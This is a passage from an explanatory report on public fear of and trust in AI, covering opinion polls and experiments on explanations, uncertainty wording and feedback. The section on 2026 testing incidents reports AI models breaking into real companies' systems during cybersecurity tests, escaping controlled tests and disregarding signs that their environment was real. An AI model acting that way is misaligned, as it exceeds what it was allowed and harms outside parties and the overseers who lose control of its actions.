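Researchers have rarely studied public opinion about the most advanced AI, let alone how predictable people think it is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that almost none of the empirical ones covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Any link between unpredictability and fear of advanced AI therefore has to be inferred from questions about other topics.

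The University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. It found that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected it to have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them expected both. Many people therefore seem to expect surprises from AI, and more of them expect bad surprises than good ones. But people can foresee outcomes they don't intend, as when a factory owner knows that her factory will pollute a river.

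The pace of AI progress has also surprised many people. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast. Someone can be surprised by how quickly chatbots improve and still find her own chatbot easy to predict, so the poll is evidence of how predictable people find the technology's future more than of how predictable they find any one system.

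Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, lists three main reasons people give in their own words for calling AI unsafe: it produces inaccurate information, bad actors can misuse it, and nobody controls or regulates it enough. Unpredictability is not on the list, although inaccurate information would worry people less if they could predict which answers were wrong.

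Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the killer robots from the film *The Terminator*, said "I don't know where it's going to land", and added that he could do nothing to control it. A pollster could reasonably classify his worry as being about jobs, catastrophe, unpredictability or lack of control.

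If fear of AI came mainly from not knowing what to expect, people who use it often should be less afraid. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this. It surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and found that 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect a negative impact (47% against 30%), even though they were heavier users. Concern about jobs may better explain this age difference, since 69% of the younger group expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of the older group.

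Using AI may also make people feel more knowledgeable about it than they are. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which reports a survey of 5,154 adults, researcher Katherine Ognyanova says that use seems to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Heavy users could therefore be calmer because AI feels predictable to them, even if they are no better at predicting it than other people.

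A survey that did ask about predictability would still not yield a simple percentage of fear that unpredictability causes. In the shock experiments, unpredictability added to people's anxiety only when they sufficiently feared what was coming. Suppose, as a rough model of this, that a person's fear follows the formula:

fear = expected harm × (1 + unpredictability)

If she rates the harm at 4 and the unpredictability at 0.5, her fear is 6. Making AI perfectly predictable would reduce it to 4, so one could say that unpredictability accounts for a third of her fear. Making AI harmless would reduce it to 0, so one could also say that harm accounts for all of it. The two shares add up to more than 100% because unpredictability adds to her fear only when she expects some harm. It would be more useful to know how much less afraid people would be if they could foresee what AI would do, but no poll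 has measured this.

### Jobs, misuse and distrust of companies

In a May poll of 2,064 American adults by CBS News (2026), 65% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the country and 18% expected it to increase the number. In the Associated Press poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern has kept rising among young adults, who increasingly expect AI to take jobs.

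People are less worried about their own jobs. In the first wave of the Annenberg survey, in February and March, 29% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, 41% were not, and the rest were not working. In the summer wave, more people expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security (69%) than employment (58%).

Worries such as losing a job to software can explain why people dislike AI in general. They don't explain fear of extinction well, because someone who expects to be replaced at work has no particular reason to expect the end of humanity. Pollsters who ask only whether AI's impact will be "negative" mix the two kinds of worry.

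Misuse is a stronger alternative to unpredictability as an explanation for the public's fear. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Respondents had to choose, so those who picked humans could also have been very concerned about AI agents. Misuse can also be unpredictable. A hospital manager may know exactly what a hacking program does but not when someone will use it against her hospital.

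In the same poll, 74% of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in both April 2025 and March 2026 whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who said they did not know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%, so some people seem to have moved from uncertainty to distrust.

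People can distrust a company even when they find it predictable. Someone may fear a company because she is quite sure it will release a dangerous product if it expects a profit. But distrust can also make an unpredictable system more frightening. If a model behaves strangely and its developer calls the problem minor, that may reassure people who trust the developer, but others will be left guessing at the cause.

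### Warnings from AI leaders

Most people can't observe the most advanced AI systems themselves, so they depend on what experts and companies say about them. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

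Landymore concludes that the public largely believes these warnings, because only 26% of respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. That conclusion may be too strong, since a person can think that Amodei is sincere but wrong, and others may have had no opinion about his motives.

An experiment gives better evidence that warnings change minds. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed 815 Americans' answers to questions about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. For each technology, one group read a version with humanlike wording and the other a plain version. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how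 language models "think", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks.

The researchers measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect / probability of the results if there is none

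A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. If someone initially thought both were equally likely, a factor of 37 would make her about 97% sure of an effect (37/38).

Humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including beliefs about losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. This agrees with the earlier finding that humanlike product descriptions did not increase trust overall. Repeated exposure over months might have more influence than a single session.

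The articles about catastrophic risks led readers to judge AI's impact on society more negatively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and to have less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The evidence on whether they became more worried about humans losing control was inconclusive. The result for safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor implies, because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading and gave them to everyone in the same order. If the later questions invited more doubt, confidence would have seemed to fall even if the articles had no effect. The questions about control had the same weakness, and with only 97 readers the experiment could have missed a real change.

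These readers also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. Earlier sections described evidence that bad outcomes lead people to see intentions in machines, and reading about disasters may have a similar effect. But the researchers counted humanlike phrases in short descriptions, which is weaker evidence than asking people whether a chatbot can think or feel.

The experiment suggests that what people read about AI matters more than whether the wording is humanlike, but it cannot show whether unpredictability alarmed them. One of the articles warned of the "rapid and unpredictable progression" of AI and compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons, so readers read about unpredictability and extreme danger in the same sentence. Slovic's research on dread suggests that the danger would matter more. Researchers could test this by describing the same possible disaster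 to all participants and telling only some of them that experts cannot foresee how AI will behave.

### Why do people in some countries fear AI less?

In the 2025 *Trust Barometer*, an international survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Chatbots in both countries rely on similar technology and give partly random answers, so differences in their actual predictability are unlikely to explain the gap.

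Trust in institutions may explain more of the gap. Biały and colleagues found that such trust can substitute for confidence in AI systems themselves. A patient who trusts her hospital may accept its diagnostic software without knowing anything about it. If people in China are more confident that their authorities will manage AI well, they have less need to predict what each system will do. Some Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, which would exaggerate the gap.

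People abroad do not share the confidence that citizens have in their own government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53% of people across the countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Fear also depends on the job people imagine AI doing. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job required traits such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could have them. People were more afraid of AI in a job when they thought it lacked the traits the job required.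 Average fear was among the highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and among the lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

The mismatch between what people expect of a job and what they think AI can do helped to predict differences in fear between countries as well as between individuals. For example, an AI judge should be especially frightening in a country where people expect judges to be merciful and doubt that AI can be. This fear is different from fear of unpredictability, because a defendant could dread an AI judge because she knows exactly how it would apply the law to her case. The study is correlational, though, and people who already fear AI may be quicker to deny that it could be warm or fair.

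### The testing incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

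Reuters reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) that OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and that neither company knew at first. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

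These incidents were only partly surprising. Anthropic was testing its models' ability to break into computer systems, so it had every reason to expect them to try, but it did not foresee that the systems would be real or that the models would continue despite signs that they were. The incidents also involved mistakes by the companies, possible harm to outsiders, and a loss of control, since nobody can stop an attack they do not know about. Someone who read about the incidents could have become more afraid for any of these reasons.

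### Did the incidents change public opinion?

Evidence that opinion shifted after the incidents is mixed. YouGov found in its poll of 18 to 21 September that concerns about AI were rising quickly. But answers to the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac questions, which pollsters repeated after the incidents, show no clear shift. The table gives the results for three questions asked at least twice in 2026.

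| Pollster | Question about AI | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Negative impact on the country over ten years? | 42% (February to March) | 39% (June to July) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Negative impact on society now? | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life? | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

The Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, before Anthropic's first disclosure, so it provides a baseline. Most participants took part in both waves, and their expectations of AI did not change significantly. Over the same months, opposition to building data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Attitudes to AI were therefore already changing in one respect, probably more because of noise and electricity bills than because of how AI systems behave.

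The September Reuters/Ipsos poll found the highest share of people who saw a negative impact since the pollsters began asking in March. It had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two polls would be about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so a 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Both polls also took place after the first disclosure, so any immediate reaction to it would already have raised the August figure.

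The answers to Quinnipiac's question barely changed over the whole period, which is the best evidence that the incidents did not make Americans much more negative about AI in general. But someone who reads that a model broke into a company's computers may become more afraid of advanced AI and still expect her own chatbot to do more good than harm. A question about human survival, asked in the same words before and after the incidents, would have been a better test.

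Comparing different polls is a poor way to look for a shift in opinion. In October, KFYI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that 57% of Americans viewed AI negatively, citing risks such as hacking and job losses. The 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a month earlier is not comparable, because that poll asked about AI's impact on society and about half of its respondents were unsure or did not answer.

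Much of the concern is also older than the incidents. In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). YouGov (2025) found that fear of human extinction from AI was already rising that year. In May 2026, 71% thought AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026), so the 64% in the Associated Press poll that September does not indicate sudden alarm about speed.

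Even a large rise in September would have been hard to attribute to the incidents. Anthropic made its last disclosure on 9 September, at about the time its researcher resigned, and Amodei's essay was in the news by 12 September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which began on 17 September, found that 69% of respondents had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. By then, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, had said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence within ten years. The midterm elections were also approaching, and data centres had become an issue in several major races. A voter whose opinion of AI worsened that month could have been reacting to the break-ins, the warnings or a data centre near her home.

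## What helps people trust an AI system as much as it deserves?

To trust an AI system as much as it deserves, people need to be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Explanations of the system's advice often don't help, because they tend to make people accept more of the advice whether or not it is right. Experiments have had better results with links to sources, honest statements of uncertainty, and designs that make people think before they see the advice, but people still accept many wrong answers.

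### Why it matters whether errors are predictable

Suppose two programs each read 100 invoices and get five wrong. Program A's errors are all among the 10 handwritten invoices, while program B's are scattered at random. An accountant has time to check 10 invoices from each program, and she catches every error in the invoices she checks.

With program A, she checks the handwritten invoices and corrects all five errors. With program B, she can only pick 10 invoices at random. Each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the number of errors she can expect to find is:

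10 × 5/100 = 0.5

On average, 4.5 of B's errors remain. She would have to check all 100 invoices to remove them all, and the program would then save her very little work.

Both programs are 95% accurate, so an accountant who expects each to be right 95% of the time has calibrated trust in both. But if she knows that handwriting causes A's errors, her trust in A can be more precise. She can rely on it for typed invoices and expect it to get only half of the handwritten ones right. If she doesn't know this, A is no more useful to her than B.

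A good remedy should therefore make people rely on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Higher reported trust does not show that this has happened. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), for example, full explanations raised programmers' average trust in an AI reviewer from 3.41 to 3.99 on a five-point scale. That increase would be an improvement if the programmers had been too wary of the reviewer, but a problem if they had already been accepting its mistakes.

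### Why experience is not enough

People might hope to learn how far to trust a system simply by using it. This works for common errors but not for rare ones. If a system fails in a share *p* of uses, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of 300 uses without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

An AI system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without a failure. Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as plausible if it would produce such a good record at least 5% of the time, so after 300 flawless uses, a rate of up to about 1% is still plausible. More generally, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* uses without a failure is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a person would need about 30,000 flawless uses, and would have to start again if the company replaced the model.

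When a system rarely fails, most of its users will never see a failure. If a million people each use the system 300 times and it fails once in every 1,000 uses, there will be about 300,000 failures, but 74% of the users will see none. Records pooled from many users are therefore much more informative than one person's experience, but people may not pay attention to them.

In the experiment by Ullrich and colleagues with a cat-feeding robot, participants chose each day between going on safari and making a dull drive to check that the cat had eaten. Some also saw a demonstration of the robot's skills or read about other people's experiences with it, but these had little or only temporary influence compared with participants' own experience. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three days in a row in the fourth week, and the cat died if its owner had gone on safari on those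 days. After the three flawless weeks, people were checking much less often, even though a failure rate of about 13% a day was still plausible.

Even a long record without a serious failure can be weak evidence of safety when such failures are rare. After a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, Tesla said it was the first in 200 million kilometres driven on Autopilot, whereas human drivers had one every 150 million kilometres on average. If Autopilot had been as dangerous as a human driver, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of going that far without a fatal crash.

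### Do explanations help?

An explanation could help users find a system's weak points. If program A highlighted the marks it had read as a 7, the accountant might notice that it read handwriting poorly. But an explanation also gives people reasons to accept the answer, and they may find those reasons convincing even when the answer is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested AI explanations on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admissions test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review. About 100 people took part in each version of each task, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right.

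On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation did not improve on this (88%), and the results for the other two tasks were similar. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong.

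The researchers also tried a version that, whenever the AI was unsure, argued for the second most likely answer too. People became less inclined to follow the AI in these cases, as they should have, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. A person who rightly doubts an AI's answer to a logic question still has to work out the correct one.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, suggests that these results are typical. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received AI advice alone by only 0.09. In the most carefully conducted studies, adding explanations to the advice improved performance by 0.05, which could have been due to chance, while in those with a high risk of bias the improvement was 0.28.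 The analysis covered only tasks in which people chose between set options, and left out studies that gave explanations afterwards to help people learn.

Language models can write explanations that are longer and more persuasive than the highlighted phrases used in older studies. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested such explanations on 308 Americans, who answered factual questions with the help of an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta and how often their own final answers were correct.

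| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources worked better, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. Overall accuracy was low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources could help more if people used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People also have to be able to judge what they find. In the translation study by Mao and colleagues, seeing the original was not enough when the text was difficult.

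Two studies also suggest that explanations persuade people more than they inform them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI, largely when its predictions were wrong, and did not meaningfully change people's accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly raised the rate of appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong advice. Appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. If an AI is right 80% of the time, for instance, anyone who starts following all its advice will rely on it appropriately 80% of the time without having learned when to doubt it.

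These findings fit the earlier evidence that explanations can make a system feel more predictable without helping people predict it.

### Learning from feedback

Explanations may be more useful when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. MIT Sloan reports that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind this result. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice, and never learned the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback.

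When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the pair did 0.30 better. The second figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), but the difference between the two figures is fairly clear. Without explanations, feedback had no clear effect.

One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to connect the feedback to. An accountant who sees which marks the program read as a 7, and later learns that the total was wrong, can work out that the program misreads certain handwriting. With only the explanation, she may just be impressed by how careful the program seems. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

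Feedback also has to be quick and accurate. A user can tell within seconds whether a chatbot fixed a spreadsheet formula, but may never learn whether its advice about changing careers was good.

Users could also practise forecasting a system's outputs. Before relying on the invoice program, the accountant could look at some past invoices, predict which ones the program would get wrong, and then check the results. This would test how well she can predict the program, and might correct her if she is overconfident. Studies of feedback suggest this could help, but the evidence is indirect because most participants were deciding whether to accept advice rather than making forecasts. Experience alone does not seem to be enough, since people who had used AI more were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

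The choice of practice cases would matter a great deal. If the accountant practised on 20 random invoices from program A, she would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no errors and might become too confident in the program. If she practised on 20 handwritten invoices, she would see about 10 errors and the pattern would be obvious. But someone would have to tell her that these invoices were unusually difficult, or she might conclude that the program gets half of all invoices wrong.

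### Stating uncertainty

A system can also help users by marking its doubtful answers. The wording it uses strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and only 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Such wording can therefore help users a lot, but it can also do a lot of harm if it doesn't reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

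Language models have some information about how reliable their answers are that their users lack. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three models' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. They calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. The 301 people in the main experiments based their estimates on the models' explanations.

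The researchers scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale that Rabanser and colleagues used for AI agents (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing). The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the standard explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. These people were also overconfident in the models on multiple-choice questions.

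Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read only a short statement, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", did at least as well as those who read a paragraph of reasoning.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They had shown people unsure, fairly sure and sure versions of answers, and they now kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they distinguished better between right and wrong answers. This was a simulation using existing data, so nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Such a chatbot might help people more, because they could learn that unsure wording meant an answer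 was more likely to be wrong.

This remedy is limited by how well models can identify their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often a model is wrong from identifying which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user, like the accountant with program B, can't tell which answers to check.

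The paper found that models' confidence usually scores between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions. It estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut that rate to 5%. Out of 100 questions, the user would then get at most 37 right answers, about two wrong ones, and no answer to the rest. A company that wants its chatbot to seem helpful has a reason not to make it that cautious.

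Stating uncertainty can help even when it doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave most of these people answers from an imaginary AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers added these phrases at random, so they were as likely to appear with right answers as with wrong ones.

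| Version | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no uncertainty | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI sometimes says "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI sometimes says "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person phrases had a statistically clear effect. They seem to have worked by making people more careful, since participants who saw one were more likely to search the internet themselves. No group did better than the participants without AI, almost all of whom used the internet.

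Random doubts would be less useful if the AI were usually right. Among participants whose AI used first-person phrases, accuracy on questions the AI got wrong was 43.6% when it sounded sure and 52.0% when it sounded unsure. On questions it got right, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.2%. If these effects stayed the same for an AI that was right in a share *a* of cases, adding a doubtful phrase would change people's accuracy, in percentage points, by:

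8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a*

This is positive for an AI that is right half the time, but negative for one that is right more than about 74% of the time. At 95%, people's accuracy would fall by about 2.4 points. The estimates behind this calculation are rough, but they suggest that a good system should express doubt only when there is a reason to. Users would also presumably learn to ignore "I'm not sure" if a chatbot added it to everything.

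### Making people think first

If people accept advice too easily, a designer can make it slightly harder to accept. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and why, but it identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The analysis covered 199 people.

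Some of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others made people choose for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% of the time with the slower ones. The share who found the right ingredient in these cases rose from 8% with the immediate designs to 27% with the slower ones. Without any AI, 49% found it, so even the slower designs left many people worse off when the AI was wrong.

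Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people were almost equally accurate with both kinds of design. Slowing people down is therefore most worthwhile when wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good. For example, a hospital might reasonably have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but there is little need for a 30-second delay before a film recommendation.

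People's opinions were a poor guide to which design served them best. They found the immediate designs less complex, and those who trusted the AI and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design based on customers' preferences could easily choose the one that misled them most often.

### Letting users adjust or question the system

Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts. When the algorithm is more accurate than its users, letting them adjust the forecasts corrects their excessive distrust. Limiting the size of the adjustments also limits the harm they can do. For example, a manager who may change a sales forecast by no more than 2% gets the say she wants without making the forecast much worse.

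But letting people adjust an algorithm's output increases their reliance on it without showing them when that reliance is a mistake. It might well persuade them to use an algorithm that is worse than their own judgement. A tight limit on adjustments would then prevent them from correcting its largest errors, the ones they would be most likely to notice.

Chatbot users have a different kind of control, since they can question the chatbot's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested whether this helps in a small preliminary study. Sixteen people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The three changed answers all went from wrong to right, so questioning a chatbot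 can help, but in this study it raised people's confidence more often than it corrected their answers.

### Making systems less humanlike

There is only weak evidence that designers could keep people from trusting AI systems too much by removing humanlike features such as names, faces and a friendly tone. This is mainly because humanlike design had little effect on trust in most of the experiments described earlier. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, for example, nearly all of the unwarranted reliance would have remained if a text box had replaced the talking humanoid.

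Telling people how language models work may be more useful than changing how the models look. The best evidence is the video by Chen and colleagues that presented the models as machines and made viewers warier of self-contradicting answers.

Removing every humanlike feature, including the word "I", could also make warnings about uncertainty less effective. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, "I'm not sure" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "It's not clear", without making the system seem more human.

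### Do people's instincts help or get in the way?

People's ordinary reactions to AI arguably make calibrated trust harder to achieve, because they take comfort in things that have little to do with reliability. In the experiments, people became more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, and they stopped checking a robot after a short run of good luck. Trust can also spread from one matter to another. In the study by Mao and colleagues, people who trusted the translation program to translate well were more willing to give it personal information, including about their relationships and finances, although a good translation is no evidence that a company will keep the text private.

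However, wariness of a system that behaves oddly can lead people to check it, which they often should. One participant in the preliminary ChatGPT study asked whether Tesla had launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first gave the car's launch date as 2008, then as 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, asked three more rounds of questions and got the right answer.

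The larger experiment with Theta had a similar result. Three of the 12 wrong answers that came with explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with self-contradicting wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may also have been easier to get right.

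Both views are partly true, but the evidence for the first is stronger. Even when Theta plainly contradicted itself, more than two-thirds of people's answers agreed with it. The other nine wrong answers contained no contradiction, so a user who checked only after seeing something strange would have missed three-quarters of the errors. As language models become more fluent and consistent, such warnings may become rarer and the remaining errors harder to notice.

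Wariness is also useful only when the surprising behavior affects reliability. A chatbot that suggests different names for a new bakery each time it is asked is no less trustworthy. But if a user asks twice for the dose of a medicine and gets two different numbers, she should check the dose with a pharmacist.

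## What should governments and companies do about public fear and trust?

Governments and AI companies can try to raise public trust in AI, make AI systems more trustworthy and let people judge the results, or treat public fear as a reason for precaution. For most systems, the best policy is probably to make them trustworthy and give people evidence they can use. Precaution makes more sense for systems that might do catastrophic harm, because outsiders still have too little evidence to be confident that these systems are safe.

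### Raising trust so that people use AI

People who want to raise trust in AI argue that it could do a lot of good, and that distrust keeps people from benefiting. Algorithm aversion, for example, could lead a farmer to ignore an accurate frost warning and lose his crop. Governments often pursue trust and safety together. According to the European Commission's page *AI Act*, the European Union's main AI law ensures that Europeans can trust AI, and the wider package of policies will also increase its use.

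But raising trust helps only when people trust a system too little. Suppose people working alone get 70% of medical questions right. If they follow a chatbot's advice in a share *f* of cases, whatever the question, and the chatbot is right in a share *a*, their accuracy will be:

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × 0.7

Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly on their own, and a publicity campaign persuades them to follow a chatbot 80% of the time instead of 60%. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 82% to 86%. If it is right only half the time, their accuracy falls from 58% to 54%. The campaign is equally persuasive in both cases, so an increase in how often people follow the chatbot doesn't show whether the campaign helped them.

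### Making systems trustworthy first

In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should try to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. She rejects the goal of increasing trust. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with their savings until his fraud collapsed in 2008, and they would have been better off trusting him less.

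O'Neill thinks an organisation cannot control whether people trust it, but can be competent, honest and reliable, and provide evidence of this. She warns that publishing more information does not help people who cannot understand or check it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Few customers will read it, and fewer could judge whether its arguments are sound.

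The main objection is that trust may not follow. Most American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car even as Waymo built up a good safety record. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, some people will be injured in crashes they could have avoided by trusting the cars sooner. Political loyalty also affects people's views of AI, and improving a model won't change that.

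This is a good reason to make evidence easier to judge, for example by publishing crash rates for driverless and human-driven cars on the same roads. It is a weaker reason to reassure people without evidence, since reassurance alone would work just as well for an unsafe car.

### Fear as a reason for precaution

Others argue that public fear should lead governments to restrict systems that nobody can reliably predict. A mistake by a very capable system might be irreversible, and the people it would harm have not agreed to the risk. On this view, developers should have to show that such a system is safe before they release it.

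The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that fear is a poor guide to regulation because frightened people neglect probabilities. He cites a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting an electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
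| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

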